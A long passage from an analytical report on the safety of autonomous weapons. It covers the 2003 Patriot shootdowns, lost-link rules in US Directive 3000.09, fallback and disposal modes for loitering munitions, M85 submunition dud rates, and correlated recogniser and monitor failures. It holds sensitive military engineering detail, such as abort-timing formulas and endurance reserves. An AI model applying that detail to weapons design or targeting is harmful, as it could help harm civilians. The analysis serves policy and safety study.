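A munition's operator does not have to steer, so neither the 4.5 seconds nor the 40 seconds applies directly. The operator's task is harder in some ways, because a driver can already see the road, while an operator responsible for ten munitions may be looking at the picture for the first time. The simulator results are still evidence against giving operators little time to judge. Urgency made people respond faster, but at least in Gold and colleagues' experiment it also made their decisions worse. An operator's mistake may also be harder to correct than a driver's, because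 a detonation cannot be undone.

### The Patriot crews of 2003

The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the board of inquiry summary that the UK Ministry of Defence published in 2004.

The battery's computer had classified the Tornado, which was returning to its base in Kuwait, as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the screen therefore meant that a missile was flying straight at the crew. The Tornado's flight path met the classification criteria, which were very broad because they covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world.

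The crew's only check was to send an identification signal, which a friendly aircraft answers with a code. They received no answer. The board suspected a fault in the aircraft's equipment, but the crew could not tell from the missing reply whether they were tracking an aircraft with a broken transponder or an enemy missile. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew contacted their headquarters through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats in general, with less attention to false alarms. They fired in what they believed was self-defence. The board thought that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

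On 2 April, the crew in the F/A-18 case apparently misjudged what the machine would do next, which the interface should have made clear. In both cases a person was present and the system's classification was wrong.

In a January 2005 report summary, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot system was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software, an approach that suits a heavy missile attack. But in the Iraq war, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training to support it.

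More involvement would not have helped the first crew much without better information. They had a minute to decide, but their only evidence was a label and the lack of a response, and both were misleading. When a weapon hands a decision to its operator, the operator's independent sources of information therefore matter at least as much as the time available.

Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* points out that people on the spot could at least disable the Patriot to prevent more shootdowns. The 2023 directive relies less on this physical access. Scharre notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that it lets supervised defensive weapons operate away from the people they protect without a special review, whereas under the previous directive, people were expected to be close enough to shut the weapon down by hand. A remote operator needs a working link to stop such a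 weapon.

### When the link to the operator fails

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of Directive 3000.09, set a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as a missile on a drone. Designers had to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, the system "does not autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an authorised operator had not already selected.

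The rule limited which targets the weapon could attack but did not require it to hold fire. If an operator had selected one tank in a convoy before the link failed, the weapon could still attack that tank but could not switch to the next one. If the operator had selected the whole convoy, it could still attack any vehicle in the convoy. This is close to the fail-safe rule proposed by Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the directive. The rule covers "degraded" links as well as lost ones, so it applies when a link carries text but no usable picture.

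A recogniser outside its validated conditions can undermine the rule without formally breaking it. Suppose the selected tank drives into a wood after the link fails, and a tractor comes out. If the munition matches the tractor to its stored image of the tank, it will attack the tractor while its records show the target that the operator chose. To apply the rule safely, designers would have to treat the operator's selection as lost whenever the munition loses track of the target.

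Following the 2012 rule was also a condition for a simpler approval process. A weapon intended for use outside the rule could still be developed and fielded if three senior officials approved it before each stage.

The Department of Defense's 2023 version omits the lost-communications sentence and instead exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when the link drops has such a mode, so it would generally still need senior approval. Scharre's comment on the new paragraph explains this test but does not discuss the deleted sentence.

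The deletion changes less in practice than it might seem to, but it does weaken a safeguard. The old text required designers to ensure a particular behaviour. The new text depends on which modes the weapon is intended to have, so it protects less well against a weapon that begins selecting targets through an oversight. Other provisions cover part of the gap. The 2023 text lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure, and requires designs that minimise the probability and consequences of failures. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its limits of time, area and other constraints must end it or obtain more input from the operator, and without a link it can only end it. However, this duty applies only when the weapon cannot stay within those limits, and losing the link does not in itself breach them.

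A buyer who wants the 2012 behaviour should therefore write it into the weapon's specification. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, making the update due by 3 September, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

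## Holding fire, loitering, diverting and returning

When no operator can respond, a munition has to hold fire and also go somewhere. Holding fire requires only a working block on the attack, not fuel, navigation or a communications link. A turret's crew can leave that block in place indefinitely, but a munition can hold fire only until its flight ends.

Loitering suits a problem that may pass, such as a cloud, a jammed link or a busy operator. The weapon needs energy, a reliable position and airspace over few people, and it stops loitering when the problem clears or its energy falls to a set reserve. Diverting means flying to empty ground or water and crashing there. It suits a weapon that can't attack or return, and someone has to choose the crash site, either before launch or over a video link. Returning has the most requirements because the weapon needs energy for the whole trip, navigation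 and a way to land, and a crew must be prepared to receive an armed aircraft.

### Five modes on one battery

The hierarchy of fallback states that Gyllenhammar and colleagues want for cars could look like this on a loitering munition.

| Mode | Entry | Exit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Full autonomy within limits | Every monitored limit holds, and the commander has allowed this mode | Any inhibition trips |
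| 2. Operator-designated targets only | The recogniser is in doubt, but the link carries a usable picture | The link fails, or no answer comes in time |
| 3. Loiter and report | Nobody can designate a target, and the munition's position is reliable | An operator responds, or the battery reaches a limit |
| 4. Return or divert | A battery limit, an operator's order, or a fault that will not clear | The munition comes down |
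| 5. Disposal | The munition is down where its own side cannot collect it, or can no longer reach a safe place | None |

The software can move the munition down this list without an operator's approval, but only an operator can move it back up.

Suppose an electric munition can fly level for 20 minutes, close to the "20-plus minutes" that AeroVironment announced for a small Switchblade in ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Switchblade 300 Block 20* (2023). It flies at 30 metres a second and searches an area 9 kilometres from its crew, so flying home takes five minutes, plus two for landing and margin. Planners have picked an open field no more than two minutes from any point in the area, and add one minute of margin. Diving, aborting and climbing back uses as much energy as one minute of level flight.

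| Minutes of flight left | What closes |
|---|---|
| 8 | An aborted dive would leave too little energy to fly home |
| 7 | The munition must turn for home, or its crew must give it up |
| 4 | An aborted dive would leave too little to reach the field with its margin, so attacks end |
| 3 | The munition must leave for the field |
| Under 2 | The field may be out of reach, which leaves only disposal |

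The munition arrives with 15 minutes of flight time left. Two minutes later, snow triggers the monitor for unfamiliar scenes, and the munition drops to mode 2. The operator looks at a vehicle beside a farm and rejects it. With 11 minutes left the link fails, so the munition climbs, circles and stores pictures to send later. With 7 minutes left it turns for home. If the link were working, the operator could choose to keep it circling for four more minutes and lose it.

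Fixed limits like these work only in calm air. A headwind of 10 metres a second cuts ground speed to 20, and a munition that turned for home with 7 minutes left would come down 600 metres short of its crew, even after using all its margin. It needed to turn back with 9.5 minutes left to keep that margin. The software has to recalculate the limit as the wind changes, and it normally estimates wind by comparing airspeed with satellite positions, which jamming can make unavailable. Lithium batteries also deliver less energy in the cold. If this cuts endurance from 20 minutes to 16, the munition can stay over the area for four minutes instead of eight.

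The munition must always keep enough energy for its last safe option. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an interim industry paper from the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, similarly recommends that designers of driverless cars ensure that a car can always make a controlled stop, with enough power in reserve to do so.

Some faults rule out several fallbacks at once. A munition that has lost its position cannot safely circle, divert or return, because it might do any of these over a town. One remedy is to navigate by camera. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a KrattWorks drone that uses a neural network to match the ground below with stored satellite images. If it loses satellite navigation, it can either return home or fly on through the jamming until the signal comes back. Fresh snow could hide the landmarks such a network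 needs and confuse the recogniser at the same time.

### What manufacturers have disclosed

Public evidence of how real weapons behave comes mostly from brochures, press releases and trade journalists. *Loitering Munitions Unpredictability*, a scholarly report, describes the operator's ability to abort only as something that makers advertise.

Harpy, a radar-hunting munition, has an automatic abort that no operator controls. *HARPY NG* (2025), a brochure from Israel Aerospace Industries, describes the weapon as "Fire and Forget" and fully autonomous. The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), an article written with the company's help, explains that Harpy compares radar signals with a stored library, dives on a match, and aborts if the radar stops transmitting. An enemy crew can therefore trigger the abort by switching off its radar, but the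 radar then stops guiding missiles, which is part of what the attacker wanted. The abort does not protect people who live beside a radar that stays on.

Harop, a related munition with a camera, relies on an operator over a two-way link with a range of about 200 kilometres. The operator can abort a dive and use the same munition against something else during its nine-hour endurance. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) confirms the nine hours and the abort. DIMSE, a database of Israeli arms exports, states that a Harop that finds no target can return to base and land. The Aviationist reports instead that IAI did not design Harpy or Harop for recovery, because landing gear or a parachute would add weight and cost, and that only test prototypes had landing gear. The Aviationist's account is more convincing because IAI helped with it and it gives a reason. If it is right, an unused Harop comes down with a 15-kilogram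 warhead, and neither IAI's Harop brochure nor its web page on Harpy explains where or in what state.

Storm Shadow is a cruise missile that British and French aircraft launch at fixed targets. Its makers' *Storm Shadow datasheet* (2019) describes an infrared seeker that compares the target with a stored picture on the final approach. AIN's *Combat Debut for Typhoon/Storm Shadow Pairing* (2021) reports that nobody can change the missile's target in flight, and that it flies to a pre-planned crash point if it cannot identify the target and the risk of collateral damage is high. The missile cannot measure that risk, so planners presumably set the risk level before launch. AIN does not describe what happens when identification fails but the risk is low. The missile might then fly on to the stored coordinates.

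Outsiders would find a diversion hard to recognise, because wreckage alone cannot show whether a missile failed or flew to a planned crash point. After British strikes in northern Iraq on 10 March 2021, Janes' *MBDA cruise missile falls short in Iraq* matched wreckage there to Storm Shadow or its French version. The UK Ministry of Defence reported that its weapons had struck their targets precisely.

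On Switchblade, a family of tube-launched munitions, the operator's abort is called a wave-off. ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020), a release from the manufacturer, claims that operators who see non-combatants near the target can abort "at any time" and then attack the same target or another. The newer models have onboard software that recognises objects. ASDNews' *AV Unveils Next Generation of Switchblade Loitering Munition* (2025) promotes this software for places with poor communications and says the models keep the wave-off. The US Army has since ordered next-generation Switchblades worth $186 million, including a model with automatic target recognition, according to AV (2026), as AeroVironment is now called. There seems to be no public account of what these munitions do if they lose contact with the operator during a dive.

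### The last moment to abort

No munition can abort literally at any time, because it needs room to pull out of the dive. Let v be its speed, γ the angle of the dive below the horizontal, and a the acceleration with which it can curve upwards. If v and a stay constant, it has to start pulling out at least

t = (v/a) · tan(γ/2)

seconds before it would hit the ground. With v = 50 metres a second and a = 15 metres per second squared, t is 0.9 seconds for a 30-degree dive, 1.4 seconds at 45 degrees and 3.3 seconds for a vertical one. Doubling the speed doubles the time. A steep attack, which IAI advertises for Harpy, therefore reaches its point of no return earlier than a shallow one at the same speed.

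*Multimode unmanned aerial vehicle* (Miralles, 2015), an AeroVironment patent, gives similar figures. Two to three seconds before impact, the aircraft can no longer avoid it, and an operator adds 0.5 to 1.5 seconds to the time needed. The operator therefore has to see the reason for aborting 2.5 to 4.5 seconds before impact, excluding link delays. At 50 metres a second, that is 125 to 225 metres from the target. If someone steps out of a doorway after that, the operator cannot abort in time. In Janes, IAI promises operators of its Mini Harpy "control up to the last moment", which can only mean up to this point.

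A munition that aborts on its own avoids the delay the operator would add. Miralles describes software that compares successive camera frames and aborts when too many pixels change abruptly, as they would if a helicopter flew between the munition and its target or smoke covered the scene. A later patent, *Multimode unmanned aerial vehicle* (2023), claims an aircraft that turns away on such a signal. The software does not have to identify what caused the change, so it does not depend on the recogniser. However, it cannot catch the error if the recogniser mislabelled a tractor from the start, because nothing in the scene changes.

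### When the link fails

A diving munition often loses its link just when an abort would matter most, because hills and trees block the signal as it nears the ground. In Miralles's patent, the munition can break off and climb until it regains contact, then send the pictures it stored in the meantime, or its makers can program it to complete the attack alone. A patent describes what an inventor wants to protect, so Switchblades in service may use neither response.

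Ukrainian manufacturers have chosen to let their drones continue the attack. DroneXL (2026) describes a small attack drone with guidance from the company The Fourth Law. Its operator picks a target up to 1,000 metres away, and the drone locks on and finishes the strike even if it loses all contact. Earlier reports on the company's TFL-1 module, such as UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*, gave the autonomous distance as 400 to 500 metres. These are largely developers' claims, though a brigade commander quoted in Defence Connect's *The Fourth Law announces successful results* says his pilots have used the module since March 2025.

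The argument for continuing is that a person has already chosen the target and jamming would otherwise defeat nearly every attack. The 2012 US rule similarly let a weapon carry on against a target the operator had selected. But nobody can abort the attack after the link drops. A drone flying at 30 metres a second needs 13 seconds to cover 400 metres and 33 seconds to cover 1,000. In 33 seconds a vehicle moving at 80 kilometres an hour, the speed DroneXL gives for a target, can travel about 740 metres, perhaps into a village. There is apparently no public description of what the drone does if it then loses sight of the vehicle.

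A strict rule for ending a flight can also cause losses. FlightGlobal's *MBDA looking at improvements including battle damage assessment capability* describes a Storm Shadow that crashed during a test in California in October 2002. The safety rules required any test flight to end if it lost communications for more than four seconds. A test range transmitter drifted off its frequency, contact broke, and the missile was brought down under the rule. The trials team kept the rule because changing it would have taken weeks, and the repeat flight in January 2003 succeeded. A test range controls the ground below, so losing a missile there wastes only money and time. In combat, a four-second limit would let an enemy with a jammer bring down missiles on whatever lay beneath them.

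Civil drones can also lose their control links, though without an opponent involved. According to Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS*, the US standards body RTCA has written procedures (DO-400) for drones whose control link stays down for too long. It modelled them on the procedures pilots already follow when their radios fail. At the time of that report, the Federal Aviation Administration still had to consider them before they could become official guidance. Such procedures work because controllers can predict the drone's route and keep other aircraft clear of it. If a weapon followed a published route after losing its link, enemy gunners could predict its route too.

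### Hazards of the fallback itself

An enemy who watches a munition circle can predict where it will be, even if its pattern is unpublished. At 30 metres a second, a circle with a radius of 300 metres takes 63 seconds, so in eight minutes the munition passes the same point seven or eight times. After an aborted dive, Miralles's aircraft can also return to the stored point where the dive began, and a gunner who watched the dive could be waiting there. Designers can vary the circle's height and centre, but only within airspace where planners have checked what lies below.

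Diverting a munition to open ground can also endanger people. A fallback may keep the munition above them for minutes, whereas an attack puts them at risk for seconds. The shortest route to an open field may cross a village, and displaced families may have moved into the field since planners marked it as empty. An operator with a working link can check the field before the munition comes down, but nobody can check it if the munition diverted because it lost its link.

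A munition that lands intact in enemy territory also gives the enemy its warhead, electronics and recogniser. The enemy could then test the recogniser to work out which decoys it attacks and which painted sheets make it hold fire. Planners can choose a landing field behind their own lines instead, but this uses more endurance. If the nearest one were five minutes away instead of two, the reserve in the example would rise from three minutes to six.

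A weapon that returns avoids capture, but it brings a live warhead back to the crew, and its route may lead enemy observers to them. The Aviationist reports that IAI's Rotem, a quadcopter that one soldier carries and controls, has an emergency return mode and a safety mechanism for recovery with the warhead fitted. The operator can then reload and reuse it.

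## Self-destruction, self-neutralisation and self-deactivation

Disposal, the loitering munition's last mode, means either destroying the munition or making sure it cannot go off later. Most of the public evidence on how well disposal works comes from land mines and submunitions, the small explosive charges that a cluster munition scatters.

The standard definitions come from a treaty on land mines, Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (United Nations, *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps*, 1996). A self-destruction mechanism automatically destroys the munition. A self-neutralisation mechanism is built in and makes the munition inoperable. Self-deactivation also makes it inoperable, but through the "irreversible exhaustion" of a component it needs, such as a battery. A draft text on autonomous weapons that states are discussing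 under the same convention names all three.

| Mechanism | Example | What remains on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Self-destruction | A timer sets off the warhead | Fragments and a crater |
| Self-neutralisation | A timer locks the firing mechanism | An intact munition with its explosive |
| Self-deactivation | The battery that powers the detonator runs flat | An intact munition with its explosive |

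Self-deactivation is a good back-up to self-neutralisation because it only needs a component to run out, whereas self-neutralisation needs a mechanism to work. The component must run out irreversibly, because a lithium battery that fails on a freezing night may deliver power again when the sun warms it, and a munition that relies on such a battery is still live.

### What the back-up has to achieve

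Suppose a munition lands in deep snow and its impact fuze, which should set off the warhead on impact, fails. A timer fires the warhead ten seconds later. If the timer fails too, the battery runs flat within days and the electronic detonator can no longer fire. If the impact fuze fails once in 20 times, the timer fails once in ten and the battery fails to run flat once in 100, one munition in 20,000 stays live. This figure holds only if the failures are independent.

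For anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance by artillery, rockets or aircraft, the protocol allows no more than 10% of activated mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up self-deactivation feature, and after 120 days no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still function as a mine.

Let s be the share of mines that fail to self-destruct, and d the share of those in which the back-up fails as well. The protocol requires

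s × d ≤ 0.001

With s at its limit of 0.1, d can be at most 0.01, so the back-up has to work in at least 99% of the mines that depend on it. If only 2% of mines failed to self-destruct, the back-up could fail in up to 5% of those mines. Mines that self-destruct late, between day 30 and day 120, would ease the requirement slightly.

Of 10,000 mines that only just meet the limit, 9,000 destroy themselves, ten still work after 120 days, and 990 remain in the ground, no longer working but still full of explosive.

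The 99% applies to mines whose self-destruction has already failed, and these may differ from mines in general. Suppose the clock circuit never starts in one mine in 200. The timer in those mines never fires, and the battery lasts for years because nothing draws on it. At least five mines in 1,000 would then stay live, five times the limit, even if each mechanism passed its own test.

The usual way of testing can hide this problem. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007), a study of a submunition with a self-destruct mechanism, calculates how many devices a tester needs, using the same kind of binomial bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv apply to classifiers. Showing with 95% confidence that no more than one device in 1,000 fails takes 2,995 devices without a failure. Showing a failure rate of no more than 1% takes 299, and by the same formula 10% takes 29. If a mine's timer and battery fail independently,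 a manufacturer can reach the one-in-1,000 limit by testing one to 1% and the other to 10%, which uses nearly 90% fewer mines at slightly lower overall confidence. But separate tests cannot check whether the failures are independent.

The protocol has been in force since December 1998, and a United Nations treaty register lists 106 parties. Its numbers do not apply to the weapons discussed so far. For remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines, it requires similar mechanisms only "to the extent feasible" and gives no failure rate. It excludes anti-ship mines at sea. A loitering munition that crashes is not a mine under the protocol, because it is not designed to explode when someone approaches. A drone built to land beside a road and wait for a vehicle would probably count as a mine.

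### Submunitions that look for a target

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states adopted in 2008, bans munitions that scatter explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each, in the United Nations text. Article 2(2)(c) excludes a munition from the ban if it has all five of these characteristics, which a British act reproduces under the heading *Definition of cluster munition and related terms* (2010):

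- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each can detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

SMArt 155, a German artillery shell, is the usual example, along with the similar Franco-Swedish BONUS. Each shell releases two submunitions, which scan the ground for armoured vehicles as they descend. Australia holds that the convention does not prohibit SMArt 155, according to the encyclopaedia article *Convention on Cluster Munitions*. Its Defence Department had earlier defended buying an advanced submunition for use against moving armoured vehicles. In a dissenting report to the Senate, the Australian Democrats (2007), a party that opposed the purchase, summarised the department's case that each submunition would find its target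 autonomously, and would self-destruct or self-neutralise if it found none.

These submunitions are among the few weapons in service that combine target recognition with a way to destroy or disable themselves. A submunition that detects no valid target cannot circle, turn back or receive new instructions, so holding fire always ends in self-destruction, self-neutralisation or self-deactivation.

The five conditions do not set a maximum failure rate, so a submunition whose electronic self-destruction failed half the time would still have the required mechanism. The limit on numbers protects people more dependably, because a shell with two submunitions can leave at most two duds (munitions that failed to explode as intended). Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical failure rate of 10%. At that rate, 500 single-warhead ATACMS missiles would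 leave 50 duds, while 500 missiles carrying 950 submunitions each would leave 47,500.

Small numbers also make the failure rate harder to measure. King and colleagues point out that firing enough sensor-fuzed weapons for a statistically sound test would be prohibitively expensive.

### What clearance teams found in Lebanon

The M85, which King and colleagues studied, fails all five conditions. Israel Military Industries (IMI) developed this 292-gram bomblet, and the type of artillery shell Israel fired carries 49 of them. The M85 has an impact fuze and, as a back-up, a slow-burning delay that starts when the bomblet arms in the air and should set off the charge 15 seconds later, normally five to seven seconds after landing. Human Rights Watch notes that experts had promoted the M85 as one of the most reliable submunitions.

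IMI claimed that fewer than 1% of M85s became duds, Ynetnews reported. British forces fired 102,802 M85s in southern Iraq in 2003. Their commanders assumed a failure rate of 0.74%, which would have left about 760 duds. An ordnance-disposal expert who worked there remembered two to four duds per shell, or 4,000 to 8,000 in all, but nobody kept systematic records.

Better evidence comes from Lebanon, where King and colleagues studied six sites hit by M85s in the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah. At four of them, a clearance team searched the surface, then used detectors to a depth of 20 centimetres, photographing each dud and recording its position. Israel had not released its firing data, so the researchers worked out how many shells had hit each site from the empty casings, base units and other debris. They left out bomblets from shells that had failed to open properly, which lowered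 the failure rate they calculated.

Three sites had enough evidence for a failure rate.

| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | At most 4 | At most 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

Together, that is 42 duds among at most 392 bomblets, or nearly 11%.

The sites are not a random sample, so they may overstate the M85's dud rate. Clearance organisations list a place only if someone has found duds there, which excludes shells that left none. King and colleagues acknowledge this skew and do not claim an average for the whole country. At another site, a different clearance organisation estimated a dud rate of 1.5% to 3% after a brief visit and recommended a fuller search.

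The skew is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If 1% of bomblets failed independently, about one shell in 100,000 would leave six or more duds, as the single shell at CBU 601 Alpha did. Missed debris is an equally weak explanation. The 17 duds at CBU 805 would be 1% of the bomblets there only if about 35 shells had opened over the site, and the team found signs of three. The team is also unlikely to have misidentified the bomblets. Israel also used a near-identical bomblet with no self-destruct mechanism, but the fuzes look different and the team had its photographs.

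IMI did not answer the researchers' questions about that second bomblet. Defense Update's *XM242 Fuze*, a trade article on a related fuze that IMI developed with the American company ATK, gives its reliability as over 99% and says most of the cluster munitions Israel fired in 2006 were of American origin. King and colleagues agree that most were American. This explains why most of the duds in Lebanon were types other than the M85, but it has no bearing on the sites where only M85s fell. The Israeli firm Elbit bought IMI in 2018 and announced that it was ending cluster munition production, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*.

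Norwegian People's Aid, which campaigns against cluster munitions and helped produce the study, reissued it in September 2025 after Lithuania left the convention. The organisation rejects recent claims that newer self-destruct mechanisms have solved the problem. Its notice contains no new field measurements, so the case against the newer mechanisms rests on the M85's record and the general difficulty of making small fuzes reliable.

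### What the range did not test

The Norwegian army had tested the same bomblet in 2006, on a much larger scale. It fired 9,408 M85s onto flat, hard gravel and found 104 duds, a failure rate of 1.11%. This low rate is strong evidence for the self-destruct mechanism only if many of the bomblets failed to explode on impact and needed it.

Nearly every bomblet exploded on impact. Only 35 armed bomblets did not, and the self-destruct delay worked in 26 of them, or 74%. With so few cases, its true reliability could be anywhere from about 60% to 85%. Another 95 bomblets never armed, and the delay starts only when a bomblet arms, so it had no effect on them. Without the self-destruct mechanism the failure rate would have been 1.38%, so the mechanism lowered it by about a quarter of a percentage point.

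The delay also fires the same detonator as the impact fuze, so a faulty detonator disables both. This is a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables a component and its back-up.

About half of the duds from normally opened shells in Lebanon were fully armed, so both fuzes had failed on roughly 5% of all the bomblets. In Norway both failed on nine of 9,408 bomblets, or 0.1%. The ground in Lebanon was also mostly hard, which should have helped the impact fuze work. If the delay had worked as well in Lebanon as in Norway, the impact fuze would have had to fail on about one bomblet in five. A less reliable delay seems more likely, but nobody recorded which explosions in Lebanon came from the delay, so the two causes cannot be separated. The gun's propellant charge may also have contributed. In Norway a stronger charge, which spins the shell faster, raised the failure rate from 0.92% to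 1.47%, but the charges that Israeli crews used are not known.

A range test of the whole weapon therefore gives little evidence about its back-up mechanism, because the weapon seldom needs it on a good range. Testers would have to disable the impact fuze and count how often the back-up works in snow, mud and woodland as well as on gravel. A loitering munition's disposal function also needs testing in difficult conditions, since it has to work when the battery is nearly empty, the air is cold and the satellite signal is gone. A successful demonstration on a warm day with a full battery is weak evidence that it will. If the function draws its power from the flight battery, the fault that brings the munition down may also prevent its disposal. A small separate battery would remove that shared cause.

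A munition that has been made inoperable can still be dangerous. IMI told an Australian Senate inquiry that the M85's "hazardous" dud rate was 0.06%, but the Australian Democrats objected that the company gave no details of its tests. The figure also counts only armed duds, on the assumption that unarmed ones are safe. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment tested that assumption by tumbling 133 unarmed duds of two types in cement mixers for up to 30 minutes, to imitate rough handling and transport. Thirty-two exploded, although the researchers had expected none to.

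Self-destruct mechanisms also have side effects. Disposal teams cannot neutralise an armed M85 by hand, as they often can with simpler bomblets, and a second fuze gives the dud another way to go off. King and colleagues also cite Human Rights Watch's finding that the promise of a low failure rate led British forces in Iraq to take less care in using the weapon.

### Detonating somewhere unknown, or leaving a dud

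The M85's delay sets off the bomblet seconds after landing, in an area where the rest of the shell's load has just exploded, so it adds little new danger. But a loitering munition that has drifted off course or run out of battery could detonate kilometres from any other explosion.

A rough calculation shows how much the place of detonation matters. Fragments from an M85 are likely to be lethal up to 12 metres away, an area of about 450 square metres. If 100 people per square kilometre are in the open and spread evenly, one detonation in 22 at a random point has someone inside that area. On average, a dud in southern Lebanon was less dangerous. The UN-backed clearance centre there estimated that there were perhaps one million duds, and by 15 January 2008 it had counted 192 civilians killed or injured, according to Human Rights Watch. This is about one casualty for every 5,000 duds.

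The comparison understates the harm duds do. Clearance teams had removed many of them by then, and residents stayed away from the rest. The owners of two of the sites King and colleagues cleared had been unable to use their land since the war. Duds also go on injuring people long after casualty counts end, and submunitions from more than two decades earlier were still affecting Lebanon when the 2006 war began. Even so, the difference is large enough to show that a detonation over inhabited ground can do more harm than a dud that clearance teams will reach.

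A large warhead, such as the 15-kilogram one on Harop, has a bigger danger area, which strengthens the case against detonating blind. If the munition can reach a field that planners have checked, detonating there leaves nothing to clear. Otherwise the better default is probably to lock the firing mechanism, let the battery run flat, and send the last known position while a link remains. The protocol on mines already requires armies to record where they drop remotely delivered mines and when those mines will self-destruct. A munition that only neutralises itself can still fall into enemy hands, but it can erase its recogniser without an explosion.

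If a munition is going to destroy itself after a crash, it should do so at once, because a timer that runs for hours may fire while residents or rescuers are standing around the wreck.

Small attack drones like those used in Ukraine are harder to classify. Each carries only one warhead, but armies launch them in numbers closer to those of submunitions, and the warhead is often small enough for a child to pick up. If 10% of 100,000 such drones came down unexploded, they would leave 10,000 live warheads, many of them far from any place an operator chose. Such drones need at least self-deactivation, because nobody will know where most of them fell.

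The harm from disposal also affects the decision to attack. The earlier decision rule assumed that holding fire caused no loss when the object was not a valid target. If holding fire leads to a disposal that causes an average loss H, a weapon with no operator should engage when p is above (L − H)/(L + M). With the earlier values of L = 100 and M = 5, an H of 10 lowers the threshold from 0.952 to 0.857. A weapon that followed this rule would attack on weaker evidence because its disposal method was dangerous. The fixed limit on unapproved attacks prevents this, and a safer disposal mechanism reduces the incentive to relax that limit.

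## Failures that the recogniser and its monitor share

A recogniser and its monitor can fail together, just as a faulty detonator could make both of the M85's fuzes fail. The cause shared by a recogniser and its monitor is usually harder to find than a faulty detonator.

Let e be the share of objects that the recogniser labels wrongly, and m the chance that the monitor stays silent when the recogniser is wrong. The rate of uncaught errors is

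u = e × m

Suppose the recogniser mislabels 2% of objects and the monitor, in its own tests, missed 10% of the cases it should have flagged. If the two fail independently, the monitor also misses 10% of the recogniser's errors, so 0.2% of objects are mislabelled and not flagged. If the monitor misses 60% of the recogniser's errors, that rises to 1.2%, or 120 uncaught errors per 10,000 objects instead of 20.

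The same monitor can have both miss rates. Suppose its developers test it on 1,000 foggy images, of which the recogniser labels 900 correctly and 100 wrongly. If the monitor fails to flag 40 of the 900 and 60 of the 100, it misses 10% of the foggy images but 60% of the recogniser's errors, and only the 60% belongs in the formula.

Measuring m takes many more images than measuring e. At an error rate of 2%, 1,000 labelled images contain only about 20 errors. If the monitor misses two of them, the estimate of m is 10%, but a binomial bound of the kind Geifman and El-Yaniv use allows a true value of up to 28% at 95% confidence. Multiplying two separately measured rates avoids the need for so many images but assumes that the two failures are independent, as with a mine's timer and battery.

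### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The best-known test of that assumption comes from ordinary software. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), engineers first proposed N-version programming in 1978. Several programmers write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority's answer is used. Multiplying the versions' failure rates gives the chance that they all fail together only if they fail independently.

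*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran a million more tests on every program and compared the results with those of a reference version that had already been through several million tests.

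Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about 100 standard deviations more than expected, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

One pair of programs is an extreme example of what this means for m. A program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 tests. A program from the University of California at Irvine failed on fewer than one test in 1,000 overall, but it failed on all 323 of those, so as a monitor it would have caught none of the Virginia program's errors. Any of the six faultless programs would have caught them all.

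Some of the shared faults were misunderstandings of mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. At least two overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that testing may remove individual slips but leave common misconceptions. If testing has that effect on a recogniser, it lowers e but raises m.

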